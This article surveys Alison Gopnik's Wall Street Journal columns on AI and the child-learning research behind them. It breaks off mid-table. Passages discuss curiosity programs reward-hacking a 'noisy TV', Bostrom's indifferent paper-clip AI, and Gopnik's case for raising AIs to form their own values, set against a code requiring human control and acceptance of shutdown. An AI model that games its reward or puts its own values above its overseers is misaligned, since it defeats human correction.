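# Alison Gopnik's Wall Street Journal columns on artificial intelligence

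## The column, its author and the research behind it

Alison Gopnik (born 1955) is an American developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. From 2013 she wrote "Mind & Matter", a Wall Street Journal column for general readers about new research on minds, most often children's. At least five of these columns are mainly about artificial intelligence (AI), the first from January 2015 and the last from July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of what she wrote about machines is based on experiments, many from her own laboratory, on how young children work out what causes what.

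Gopnik earned her first degree in psychology and philosophy at McGill University. She completed her doctorate at Oxford in 1980 under the psychologist Jerome Bruner, with a thesis on the speech of one-year-olds. She joined Berkeley in 1988 after working at the University of Toronto. She is best known for the "theory theory", the idea that children learn about the world much as scientists do, by forming theories about how things work and changing them when the evidence contradicts them. Her popular books include *The Scientist in the Crib* (1999, with Andrew Meltzoff and Patricia Kuhl) and *The Philosophical Baby* (2009). The National Academy of Sciences elected her a member in 2025.

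Gopnik's interest in AI predates the column. To make the theory theory precise, she modeled children's inferences with Bayesian networks, a tool from computer science that represents causes and effects as a diagram with probabilities attached. She also belongs to Berkeley's AI research group. She therefore wrote about AI as a colleague of people who build it, and with a stake in the view that machines have something to learn from children.

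### Format, dates and inventory

Mind & Matter columns were short, and the one of 7 March 2014 runs to about 600 words. Like many others, it presents a puzzle from everyday life, describes a recent study, naming its authors and their universities, and closes with a thought about what it might mean. A podcast of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, introduced Gopnik as alternating on the column with Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford.

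Gopnik's archive, *The Wall Street Journal Columns*, lists 120 pieces, beginning on 8 March 2013. It has 26 for 2014, which is one a fortnight, then 16 for 2015 and roughly one a month for the next few years. After that the list thins out, to three pieces in 2021 and one in 2022. These are the columns on AI, together with two on neighbouring subjects:

| Date | Title | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
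| 8 January 2015 | Why Digital-Movie Effects Still Can't Do a Human Face | digital faces |
| 22 January 2015 | What a Child Can Teach a Smart Computer | AI |
| 4 May 2018 | Curiosity Is a New Power in Artificial Intelligence | AI |
| 10 January 2019 | A Generational Divide in the Uncanny Valley | robots |
| 20 March 2019 | What AI Is Still Far From Figuring Out | AI |
| 5 November 2020 | What AI Can Learn From Parents | AI |
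| 22 July 2022 | What AI Still Doesn't Know How to Do | AI |

Five of the 120 columns, about 4 percent, are about AI, so this was never a technology column. The share grew, from one of the 88 columns published through 2017 to four of the 32 published after that.

Gopnik also mentions computers in columns on other subjects, such as social media, screen time and coding contests. In one, published on 21 March 2014, she described a sinister "Device" that captures a girl's brain at the age of two and never lets go, then revealed that the Device was the printed book and the girl was herself. She argued that each generation views its children's technology with more alarm, and more hope, than the facts support. Eight years later, she classed AI as the same kind of technology as the book.

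It is unclear when the column ended. The archive stops in July 2022. A speakers' agency profile, Macmillan Speakers' *Alison Gopnik*, dates the column from 2013 to 2024, while the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (recorded in October 2025), spoke of ten years, which would put the end in 2023. The archive is too incomplete to resolve this. It omits Gopnik's Journal piece of 9 December 2021, *What Children Lose When Their Brains Develop Too Fast*, though the newspaper labelled it an essay, so it may not have counted as a column. It also omits The Wall Street Journal's *What Good Comes From Pretending?*, on how pretend play may prepare children to reason about what might have been. Because of these gaps, the count of five columns on AI is a minimum. No Journal column by Gopnik that mentions ChatGPT has been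 found, so her views on it have to come from what she said and wrote elsewhere.

### The block machine

The experiment that best explains Gopnik's thinking about AI does not involve AI. In her column of 7 March 2014, "Why You're Not as Clever as a 4-Year-Old", she described a box that lights up when someone puts certain blocks on it. (The experimenter actually controls it with a hidden pedal.) Researchers call the box a blicket detector, "blicket" being a made-up word for a block that sets it off. The player has to work out which blocks are blickets.

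Gopnik invited readers to try a problem. An experimenter puts a round block on a machine three times, and nothing happens. Then she adds a square block next to the round one, and the machine lights up. Most adults conclude that the square block activates the machine and the round one does not.

That follows only if a single block can set off the machine. The machine could instead need two blocks at once, just as some microwave ovens need you to press both "cook" and "start". In that case the round block may be as necessary as the square one, and we can't conclude anything from its three failures, because it was alone each time. The evidence so far fits both rules.

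Suppose the player had first seen a different pair of blocks, one triangular and one rectangular, that each do nothing alone but light up the machine together. This result fits the combination rule but is hard to reconcile with the single-block rule. A player who has understood this should reconsider the round and square blocks and put both on the machine. The player carries over a belief about the kind of rule the machine follows, since the blocks themselves are new. Psychologists call such a belief an overhypothesis, a hypothesis about which hypotheses are likely.

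The study behind the column, *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, appeared in the journal Cognition. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues showed 4- and 5-year-olds and Berkeley undergraduates the same sequence of demonstrations. Some participants first saw blocks that worked on their own, others saw blocks that worked only as a pair, and then everyone saw the same ambiguous events with new blocks.

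In the first experiment, with 32 children, those who had seen the pair called the counterpart of the round block a blicket 66 percent of the time, while the students did so 24 percent of the time. But the children might just have liked saying yes, or used the word "blicket" more loosely than adults do. So in a second experiment Lucas and colleagues also asked which blocks the participants would use to turn the machine on. After the training with pairs, 21 of 25 children chose more than one block, compared with 10 of 28 students. After the training with single blocks, no child chose more than one, which is evidence against the idea that children simply like piling things up.

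A third group in that experiment saw no training, and the children in it leaned towards the single-block rule, as adults do. The children had the same first guess as the students but dropped it more readily.

The column slightly simplified this result by saying that the students behaved as if the machine would always follow the obvious rule, when 10 of the 28 had chosen a combination. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the children sat alone with an experimenter, while the students took part in groups and wrote their answers on paper for course credit. These differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap, particularly as children and students did about equally well when the machine followed the ordinary rule. The children came from university preschools and local museums, so they were not a representative sample of the world's 4-year-olds.

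Later work addressed part of that worry. In a column of 29 September 2017, Gopnik reported a study that gave the test to 290 children from American preschools for low-income families and from poor families on the outskirts of Lima, Peru. The low-income American children had smaller vocabularies than middle-class children and did worse at planning, but they solved the block problem just as well. So did the Peruvian children, who did better than adults in both countries.

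### Why the children won

Lucas and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. In one common form, the new odds of a hypothesis equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is true.

Some invented numbers show how this can favour the less experienced learner. Suppose the triangle and rectangle demonstration is 20 times likelier under the combination rule than under the single-block rule, which could still produce it if a good block occasionally failed. A child who initially gives the combination rule one chance in five has odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 20 raises them to 5 to 1, or 83 percent. An adult with twenty years' experience of light switches and doorbells might start at one chance in a hundred, or 1 to 99, which becomes 20 to 99, or about 17 percent.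 The adult therefore still favours the wrong rule, although both reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

On this account, adults' knowledge is a handicap only in unusual situations, where children learn better. According to the paper, adults are the better learners if better learning means being right more often in familiar situations. The headline used the phrase "not as clever", but the experiment measured open-mindedness.

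Another possibility is that children's minds may be more flexible in themselves, whatever they know. Christopher Lucas, the study's lead author, called this "one big question" for the future in the university's announcement, which Medical Xpress carried as *Preschoolers can outsmart college students at figuring out gizmos* (2014). A later paper, *When Younger Learners Can Be Better*, found the same advantage of youth across three kinds of problem and still put forward both explanations. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to build machines that borrow from children. If children do better only because they know less, an engineer can copy them by starting a program with weak assumptions, but if they search for answers differently, the engineer has to find out how.

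A different use of the machine lends some support to the first explanation. *Adventures in Experimenting On Toddlers*, another of her Wall Street Journal columns, describes a puzzle in which two orange blocks light up the machine, a green one and a blue one do not, and two red ones do. The machine lights up when the blocks match. In July 2019 Gopnik reported that 18-month-olds grasp this easily but American 3-year-olds have trouble with it, apparently because they have learned to attend to objects more than to the relations between them. Chinese 3-year-olds had no such trouble. So at least some of the narrowing comes from what children pick up around them, and it can begin well before school.

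### Explore and exploit

Gopnik went on from the blocks to a much larger claim, using terms from computer science. Exploiting means quickly choosing whatever is most likely to work now, while exploring means trying many options, including unlikely ones, with no promise of an early reward. A diner who explores the menu instead of ordering the usual dish will eat some bad dinners but may find a better dish. Any learner with limited time faces a trade-off between the two, and a good strategy is to explore first and narrow down later.

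In the March 2014 column, she suggested that childhood may have evolved as a way of following that strategy. In another column that spring, she noted that young chimpanzees gather as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, whereas children in foraging societies don't do so until their teens. Her explanation for this long dependence is that it lets children learn. Adults feed and protect them, so they are free to find things out without having to be useful. Other species divide the work differently, and she wrote in 2021 that scout bees explore while worker bees exploit.

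In December 2017 Gopnik described some evidence for a link between slow growth and learning, from the entomologist Emilie Snell-Rood's work on cabbage white butterflies. The better learners took longer to mature and laid fewer eggs, and when Snell-Rood gave the insects a hormone that sped up their development, they learned less well. Arguments about why childhood evolved rarely include an experimental intervention like this, though butterflies are very different from 4-year-old children.

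The block experiment is weaker support for the claim than it appeared in the column. The children in it did not explore anything. They watched an adult place the blocks, drew a conclusion and said what they would do. This shows open-mindedness about explanations, which is different from choosing to try an unlikely option even when it means giving something up. In a later paper on exploration, Liquin and Gopnik therefore count the 2014 result as indirect support. It is a reasonable guess that children who are open-minded about explanations will also try unlikely options, and much of Gopnik's advice to AI researchers depends on it.

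### The machines on the other side of the comparison

The columns compare children with several kinds of AI, nearly all of them forms of machine learning. Gopnik explained in 2020 that in machine learning, people give a program a goal and many examples of success and failure, and leave it to work out how to reach the goal.

Deep learning does this with networks of many layers, loosely modelled on nerve cells. The program repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections in the network until it picks up the statistical patterns in a large set of data, such as what photographs of cats have in common. Gopnik would return to the contrast with the block machine, where children learned a new kind of rule from a handful of events.

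In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward. "Explore" and "exploit" are common terms in the field because a program that settles too soon on the first action that brings a reward may never find a better one.

A large language model is a deep-learning program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can write an essay or hold a conversation by making these predictions one after another. Developers now usually train these models further, often with reinforcement learning, so prediction describes their initial training better than it does everything they learn later.

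The child machine is older than any of these and was only a proposal. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested, in the paper that introduced the Turing test, building a machine with the mind of a child and teaching it, instead of trying to program an adult mind. In 2022 Gopnik presented this idea as a second, harder Turing test, in which a computer has to learn about the world as a child does. Her laboratory tried the test on GPT-3, an early large language model, using a version of the block machine.

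## Learning, games and goals: the columns of 2015 to 2020

Gopnik brought up Turing's child machine in her first column on AI, "What a Child Can Teach a Smart Computer" (22 January 2015). The literary agent John Brockman had asked contributors to his website, Edge, what they thought about machines that think. Gopnik preferred to ask whether machines could learn as well as a 3-year-old. She thought they couldn't, partly because people had done much of the work behind the machines' recent successes, and partly because machines were bad at coming up with new ideas to test. Her next three columns on AI discussed other things children have and machines lack: curiosity, goals of their own, and parents.

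### Labelled data and new hypotheses

By 2015 deep learning had made computers good at naming what is in a photograph. Gopnik credited the internet, which had given computers huge numbers of pictures that people had already sorted, for instance by posting a photo of a cat and calling it a cat. She wrote that the computers themselves had no new powers. She joked that we all work for Google's computers while believing we are having fun with LOLcats. In a longer version for Edge, *Can Machines Ever Be As Smart As Three-Year-Olds?* (2015), she added that a baby can learn to recognise a cat from just a few examples.

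The history of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the breakthrough, mostly supports her. Its makers found candidate pictures through search engines, which relied on the words people had put near pictures online. They then paid tens of thousands of workers, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to check what each picture showed. People did sort the data, but much of the sorting was paid piecework rather than something they did for fun. The Economist's *A sense of curiosity is helpful for artificial intelligence* (2018) lists labelling among the manual tasks that make this kind of learning expensive.

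The column left out computing power. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won ImageNet's annual contest by a wide margin, after five to six days of training on two graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. The basic method dated from the 1980s, but training a network of that size had been impractically slow. Faster chips and better training techniques therefore contributed to the success, along with the data. Gopnik gave computing power some of the credit in a 2017 Scientific American article.

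Gopnik's larger claim was that statistical patterns take a learner only so far, and that a more powerful way to learn is to form hypotheses about how the world works and test them. Her example in the Edge version was astronomy. Tycho Brahe's enormous set of observations made it possible to predict where objects in the sky would appear, but Kepler's theory produced entirely new kinds of prediction. A later book chapter, excerpted in Smithsonian Magazine, uses the example of spam filters, which learn from millions of labelled messages which words and misspellings tend to go together. An invitation Gopnik received from the editor of an unfamiliar biology journal had none of those features, but she could work out that it was suspicious by thinking about why someone would send it.

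Gopnik granted that machines could already test hypotheses very well. The hard part is deciding which ones to test. Five blocks can go on the block machine in 31 combinations, and each combination may or may not light it up, so there are about two billion possible rules (2 to the power of 31), too many to try one by one. Gopnik wrote that children are nevertheless good at picking the right sort of weird hypothesis, sometimes better than adults, and that we have almost no idea how they do it.

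The block experiments support only part of this. The children accepted an unusual idea more readily than the students did, but the experimenters had supplied the idea through their demonstrations. Gopnik's other claim, that computers couldn't begin to match preschoolers at forming new ideas, is much harder to defend after the mathematical discoveries that AI systems made in 2026.

Two related columns are about how machines look. Two weeks before the first AI column, Gopnik argued that making a convincing digital face is a harder test than conversation, because people notice the slightest error in an expression, and that film-makers still had to copy the movements of real actors. Adults find almost-human faces creepy, an effect known as the uncanny valley. In January 2019 she reported on a study of 240 children aged 3 to 18 in which realistic robots did not bother those under about 9, who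 had no trouble with the idea that a robot has a mind.

### Curiosity as prediction error

In May 2018 Gopnik described a program, built by computer scientists at Berkeley, that looks for things to learn because it earns a reward whenever its predictions turn out wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly when rewards are rare. In the video game Super Mario Bros., for example, a player has to find out how to jump over obstacles before there is much to score. The program explores a little like Gopnik's 4-year-old granddaughter. With a new phone, Gopnik made a call and stopped there, while her granddaughter swiped and poked until she found functions Gopnik hadn't suspected.

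Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, explain how it works. At each step the program sees the screen, chooses an action and predicts what will come next. It does not predict every pixel. One neural network first reduces the screen to a list of 288 numbers, called features. A second network takes those features and the chosen action and predicts the features of the next screen. The reward is the squared distance between the prediction and what actually happens:

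reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

Here η is a constant that sets the scale. As the second network gets better at predicting a situation, the reward for that situation shrinks, and the program gains more by going somewhere new.

Much then depends on what the features contain. Pathak and colleagues train the first network on a separate task, working out from the features of two successive screens which action came between them. If Mario is higher on the second screen, the action was probably a jump, so Mario's height is useful and the features come to include it. Leaves blowing in the background move the same way whatever the player presses, so they give no clue to the action and nothing in the training favours keeping them.

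In an invented example with two features and η = 1, the program predicts (4, 0) the first time Mario jumps at a pipe, and the result is (3, 2). The squared differences are 1 and 4, so the reward is 5/2, or 2.5. After many attempts it predicts (3, 1.8), and the reward drops to 0.04/2, or 0.02, leaving little to gain from the pipe. If a program instead predicted raw pixels, and its predictions for ten pixels of moving leaves were each off by 3, the leaves alone would add 10 × 9/2, or 45, to the reward at every step. That reward would stay high because the breeze is so hard to predict, and the program could spend its time watching leaves.

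With curiosity as its only reward, the program got through more than 30 percent of Mario's first level. It also learned to kill or dodge enemies, possibly because a player who keeps dying sees only a small and increasingly predictable part of the game. It could not cross a pit 38 percent of the way through, which requires an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Without further training, it got much farther in the third level than a program that had trained only there. More training on the third level made it worse, because it was stuck at a hard spot with nothing new to see and so had almost no reward to learn from. Pathak and colleagues compare this state loosely to boredom.

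Gopnik correctly wrote that the program did much better than standard reinforcement learning, but the evidence comes from a different game, because the Mario experiments had no such comparison. In VizDoom, a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, the only reward was for finding a vest. Starting at least 270 steps away, the standard program never found it and the curious one reached a perfect score. From 350 steps away, the curious program succeeded in 66 percent of runs, which probably means two out of three. The column also presented the program as growing out of research on children. The paper does mention a three-year-old on a playground, but the idea of rewarding prediction error goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

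Three months after the column, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) published a follow-up, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They ran programs driven only by curiosity in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The programs scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, and a version given far more training discovered 11 levels of Mario. When two of the programs played Pong against each other, their rallies went on so long that they broke the software running the game. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity works well in games partly because designers lay out new things to draw players onward.

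This study weakened one point in the column. Gopnik had called the program's focus on what matters to its actions one of two crucial things about it. Burda and colleagues replaced the trained features with the output of an untrained random network, and the program still beat random play in 70 percent of the Atari games. The trained features seemed to help more when the program moved to an unfamiliar Mario level with a different colour scheme.

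The method also has a well-known weakness called the noisy TV problem. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the program an action that changed the channel at random. The training that filters out leaves doesn't filter out the television, because the program's action changes the picture. Suppose one feature jumps unpredictably between 0 and 10. The best guess is 5, which is always off by 5, so the television yields a reward of 25/2, or 12.5, every time, while the familiar pipe yields 0.02. In the experiment the television slowed learning drastically, though some runs eventually reached the goal. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats this as reward hacking, in which a program collects its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

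One remedy, also from Schmidhuber in 1991, is to reward improvement in prediction instead of error. A program then gets no reward for random noise, because its predictions of the noise never improve. Pathak and colleagues knew of this idea but thought there was no practical way to measure improvement. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests several methods, including a new one, on a grid where half the cells show fixed patterns and half show random ones. Schmidhuber's original curiosity reward left an average error of 7.1 on the predictable half, about the same error as the best possible guess would give on the random half. His second version reduced it to 2.9.

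This kind of curiosity remained useful in reinforcement learning. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) still describes prediction error as a key component of the best exploration methods. But the large language models that soon dominated AI first learned from text that people had already written. According to The Washington Post's *Is that chatbot smarter than a 4-year-old?*, Gopnik later became interested in a different drive, "empowerment", which roughly means having control over what happens. That might help with the noisy television, since a viewer who can't choose what comes on has little control over it.

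### Choosing the goal

The curious program still pursued a goal its programmers had given it. This was Gopnik's main complaint about AI in *What AI Is Still Far From Figuring Out* (20 March 2019), a column about Brockman's essay collection *Possible Minds*, to which she had contributed. She began with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program, which plays chess better than any grandmaster. She wrote that it would be hopeless at the chess her 3-year-old grandson Atticus played. In "Attie Chess" the player throws all the pieces into the wastebasket, takes each one out, tries to stand it on the board, then throws them all away again.

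The joke is partly that picking up scattered chess pieces is much harder for a robot than playing chess. The more serious part is that Atticus made up the game. Gopnik argued that machines get better and better at reaching an objective that a person has set, such as winning at chess or matching judges' past decisions, but that people can change the objective. A judge can argue that slavery should be illegal, and a curator can make the case for Cubism when nothing like it has hung in a museum before. She added that people do this without sliding into relativism, in a way "that we don't understand at all".

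AlphaZero fits this argument better than it fits her account of how machines learn. She wrote that the basic technique is to give a computer millions of examples of games, images or past judgments, along with feedback. AlphaZero had no human games to learn from. It started with the rules and learned from the results of millions of games against itself, so her 2015 point about data that people have already sorted doesn't apply to it. But people still supplied the rules and made winning the aim, and AlphaZero could not have decided to play Attie Chess instead.

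This may not be a permanent difference between people and machines. The Mario program had no instruction to dodge enemies, but learned to because it helped with something else. People's new goals might also come from older ones they never chose, such as a wish for fairness or novelty. Gopnik could reply that the judge asks whether the old goal was right, rather than only finding a new way to reach it. AlphaZero does not do this, but without an account of how people do it, it is hard to say what a machine would need to do the same. That October, she returned to what machines might learn from babies at greater length in "The Ultimate Learning Machines", a Journal essay separate from the column.

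### Alignment as parenting

A machine that could change its own objectives would also be harder to control. In "What AI Can Learn From Parents" (5 November 2020), Gopnik illustrated this worry with a story from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone gives a very intelligent AI the goal of making paper clips and it melts down pots, cars and skyscrapers for the metal. She wrote that social media may already be a mild version of this, because Facebook and Twitter maximise clicks, and outrage gets more clicks than sober information. In both cases, what the machine pursues differs from what people want. Closing that gap is the alignment problem, which is also the title of a book by the writer and programmer Brian Christian.

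She took from Christian's book the suggestion that parents might have something to teach AI researchers. Like the researchers, parents try to give intelligent beings good values, whether that means getting a toddler to nap or keeping a teenager off drugs. But good parents don't want exact copies of themselves. They hope their children will become independent, with values that may turn out better than their own. An AI that only guessed our wishes and served them would be a kind of Stepford wife, she wrote. She thought it might be better to raise AIs than to program them for obedience, and that if we ever build machines with truly human-level intelligence, "we may need to give them mothers."

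Gopnik gets the paper-clip story slightly wrong when she writes that the AI does what it thinks its creator wanted. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom points out that such an AI may understand what its makers meant and still not care, because its goal is the one they actually gave it. The mistake matters because clearer teaching should fix a misunderstanding but won't help if the machine understands and is indifferent. The social media example raises another difficulty, because a company that earns money from attention may be getting just what it wants from its algorithm. The conflict would then be between the company and its users.

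The comparison with children is also weakest when it comes to indifference. In *Raising an AI Teenager*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson describes the traditional hope of machine learning as giving a model only the ability to learn, so that intelligence might develop much as it does in children. But evolution has also equipped children to become attached to the people who look after them and to care what those people think. Parents build on these motives and don't have to create them. A machine may have no such motives unless someone works out how to build them in.

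Children also have very little power. A 2-year-old who rejects every rule can do only limited damage, and by the time children are strong, they have had years of correction and live among millions of other adults who can restrain them. Bostrom's AI is dangerous because it is more capable than the people who made it, and parents have no experience of raising a toddler who could outwit and overpower them.

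Gopnik gave her best reply in a later column for the Association for Psychological Science, *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*. She argued that people often don't know what they want, or want things that conflict, as when they scroll through bad news instead of working. A machine designed to serve our wishes would therefore have no fixed goal. The world changes too, so each generation has to revise some of its values. Caregivers already handle both problems. They pass on what earlier generations learned and give children a protected place to try something different.

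She also contrasted care with the social contract, in which independent parties trade off their interests. A father looking after a helpless baby extends his own interests to include the baby's, rather than bargaining with it. This partly answers the objection about power, since care is a relationship between unequals, but care works because the stronger side cares about the weaker one. If machines became the stronger side, they would have to care about us, and Gopnik's advice is mostly about how we should care for them. The parenting comparison also doesn't explain where a machine would get the motives that children are born with. It is more useful for deciding how much freedom to give an AI whose motives are already reasonably good.

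That is close to the situation in the story Gopnik recommended in both columns. In Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), people raise childlike AIs called digients, first as a kind of game. When the company that makes the digients closes, a few owners keep raising theirs for years because they have come to love them. The owners have to decide when to overrule the digients and when to let them choose. The digients are affectionate and no threat to anyone, so the novella is a good test of what people might owe to an AI they have raised, but it can't show that raising an AI would make it safe.

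Microsoft has since proposed nearly the opposite priority for its own models. In September 2026 it released a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to keep humans in control. The code should guide the company's models from 2027, Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Under such a code, an AI that acted on values it thought better than its makers' would be malfunctioning, whereas Gopnik might consider it a success.

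The two views are compatible if control is only a stage. Parents don't let a toddler decide whether to cross a busy road, and they loosen the rules as the child shows better judgment. Gopnik's argument is mainly about where that process should lead, while a company releasing a model next year has to decide how to begin. Both face the harder question of what evidence would justify giving a machine more freedom. AI developers have no equivalent to the years of living with a child, with motives much like their own, that parents have to judge by.

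## Large language models as cultural technologies: the column of July 2022

In 2020 Gopnik had written about machines that people might one day need to raise like children. By June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was saying that LaMDA, a large language model that Google had trained further on dialogue, was already sentient. He had come to this conclusion after talking to it. Gopnik responded in "What AI Still Doesn't Know How to Do", her last known AI column and the first about large language models.

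Gopnik thought that people asking whether language models were sentient were asking the wrong question. Researchers were divided on a milder version of it, whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 specialists in language processing, in which 51 percent thought it could and 49 percent thought it couldn't. In The New York Times' *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?* (2022), Colin Allen, who studies cognition in animals and machines at the University of Pittsburgh, said that a model's dialogue is no evidence even of the kind of sentience that very primitive animals probably have.

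Gopnik's column probably first appeared online on 15 July 2022, though sources disagree about the date. Mitchell and Krakauer date it 15 July, as do Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, where Gopnik was citing her own work. The column's web address also contains a number that, read as a computer timestamp, falls on 15 July. A blog post of 20 July, *What AI Still Can't Do* (2022), gives the date as 18 July. Gopnik's archive lists the column under 22 July, but it must have appeared earlier, because the blog post contains its opening paragraphs.

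### The wrong categories

Gopnik began by briefly explaining how large language models predict the next words in a text. She then raised the natural question of whether such a model is smart or more like Professor Irwin Corey, a comedian whose learned-sounding speeches made no sense. She answered that intelligence and agency are "the wrong categories" for it. She called the models cultural technologies, like writing, print, libraries and search engines, because they pass information from some people to others. In her view, it makes no more sense to ask whether GPT-3 is intelligent or knows anything than to ask the same of her university's library.

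Mitchell and Krakauer count her among those who deny that the models understand language. That is fair but incomplete, because she also thought it was as wrong to call the models stupid as it would be to call a library stupid.

She explained the mistake by saying that people are natural animists, who see agents in rivers, trees and dishwashers that won't work. She objected to the phrase "an AI" because it makes a computation sound like a person, though she had used it herself in November 2020. Computer scientists had long called much the same tendency the Eliza effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot that convinced some users that it understood them. The tendency explains how Lemoine could have been wrong, but it can't show that he was, because people also see minds in things that have them, such as dogs.

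The column then gives a short history of cultural technologies. Language let one hunter tell another where to find game, writing preserved the knowledge of grandmothers who had lived hundreds of years earlier, and print, library catalogues and search engines each gave people access to more minds across greater distances. Language models continue the series by summarising billions of sentences and making new ones from them. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 does the same with pictures.

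Gopnik argued that a model needs more than what people have already written down, because culture depends on innovation as well as imitation. Copying saves each generation from rediscovering everything, but there would be nothing worth copying if nobody looked at the world afresh. She thought that language models were terrific imitators but that even very young children were better at innovation.

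Near the end she called worries about superintelligent, malign machines "at the least, overblown", but the column gives little support for this. Even if a language model is a kind of library, other AI systems are not. AlphaZero pursues a goal, and so does the paper-clip machine that Gopnik had used as a warning in 2020. Engineers can also build a language model into a program that takes actions. The analogy is a reason not to fear GPT-3 as a scheming agent, but we can't use it to predict what people will build next.

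Gopnik also discussed the harm a technology can do without being an agent. Cheap printing spread Benjamin Franklin's pamphlets on democracy, but in France, as the historian Robert Darnton showed, it also spread a great deal of libel and obscenity that contributed to the worst of the Revolution. A language model inherits the prejudices of the people whose words it learned from. Societies responded to earlier technologies by inventing fact-checkers, librarians, libel laws and privacy rules. Gopnik wanted equally inventive institutions for language models but didn't say what they should be. Libel law usually needs an author or publisher to hold responsible, and it is not obvious who that is when a model writes the sentence.

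### Two columns that prepared the idea

Some of this was already in "The Kid Who Wouldn't Let Go of 'The Device'", the March 2014 column in which the frightening invention turned out to be the printed book. Gopnik supported the joke with psychology, noting that skilled readers can't help reading a word they see and that reading takes over parts of the brain that evolved for other purposes. She also cited Socrates' fear that writing would destroy the old arts of memory and discussion, and said he had been farsighted. In 2022 she cited another of his worries, that people might believe things just because someone had written them down, and she again thought he was right.

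In the 2014 column, Gopnik reviewed *It's Complicated*, danah boyd's book about teenagers on social media. Boyd found them doing what teenagers have always done, such as flirting, gossiping and bullying, except that a taunt once soon forgotten in the locker room could now spread around the world and remain online. Gopnik mostly advised calm, because teenagers were learning to cope. By 2022 she was asking for new laws and institutions. The two positions are compatible, since people did eventually adapt to print, but in the later column she gave more attention to how much work it took to adapt.

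The other half of the argument comes from "Innovation Relies on Imitation", published on 1 October 2020. It describes research on 19 public programming contests that the software company MathWorks held between 1998 and 2012. Nearly 2,000 people submitted more than 45,000 entries, and they could all see one another's scores and copy one another's code. About 75 percent of the entries were "tweaks", small changes to an existing solution. Others were "leaps", which differed greatly from anything submitted before. Most leaps failed, but a successful one could improve the best score a lot and give later contestants something new to refine.

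*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) found 16 successful tweaks for every successful leap. Three quarters of the entries were tweaks. If the rest were all leaps, a tweak was about five times as likely to succeed as a leap. A follow-up study, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (2020), looked at the contestants instead of the entries. Gopnik reported that some people nearly always copied and some nearly always went their own way, but the "pragmatists" who switched between the two were by far the most likely to score highly.

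These results make the division in the 2022 column look too sharp. Most of the successful steps in the contests were copies with small improvements, so a machine that could only tweak might still contribute a great deal. But the contestants got a score for every attempt, which told them whether a change had worked, and a language model working from text alone gets no such score.

### What GPT-3 got wrong

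As evidence that children innovate and models don't, Gopnik cited an experiment from her own laboratory. She wrote that 4-year-olds experimented with an on-screen block machine and got the right answer after a few trials, while "GPT-3 bombed". Two 2022 papers that Gopnik co-authored give a more complicated account.

Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) report the experiment with children in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*. They tested 85 children aged 4 and 5 at a science museum. Each child first watched a video of two machines, one striped and one with polka dots. For about half the children, the video clearly showed that one machine needed a single blicket (a block that helps to set off a machine) and the other needed two together. The rest saw ambiguous demonstrations. Every child then got a third machine with three new blocks and could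 try any combination for as long as they liked. At the end, the experimenter asked whether each block was a blicket.

On average, the children lit the machine within half a minute and played for about three minutes in all. About two-thirds tried the same blocks in a different order, and about one in six tested the machine with nothing on it. Among those who had seen both rules, 71 percent collected enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32 percent of the others. The children did not always answer correctly. Overall they were more likely to call a block a blicket if it was one, though in one of the four conditions the difference apparently fell short of statistical significance. Kosoy and colleagues suspect that the children were also testing ideas the experimenters hadn't planned for, such as whether order mattered or the machine was unreliable.

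For the machines' half, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, gave the problem in words to GPT-3 and to PaLM, a large language model from Google. The script described the two demonstration machines, then six or seven tests of the third machine and their results. It ended by asking which objects were blickets and whether the third machine worked like the striped one or the dotted one. PaLM also got a second version, in which the two demonstrations came with the answers filled in. These are the blocks each model named, with its choice of rule where the script contained enough information to decide:

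| Demonstrations | Third machine needs | GPT-3, plain script | PaLM, plain script | PaLM, answers filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules clear | one blicket | the blicket and 6 other blocks; right rule | the blicket and 1 other; wrong rule | only the blicket; right rule |
| Both rules clear | two blickets | both blickets and 1 other; right rule | only the two blickets; right rule | only the two blickets; right rule |
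| Rules unclear | one blicket | the blicket and 7 others | none | the blicket, and 1 other as a "maybe" |
| Rules unclear | two blickets | both blickets and 7 others | only the two blickets | 1 of the 2 blickets, and 1 other as a "maybe" |

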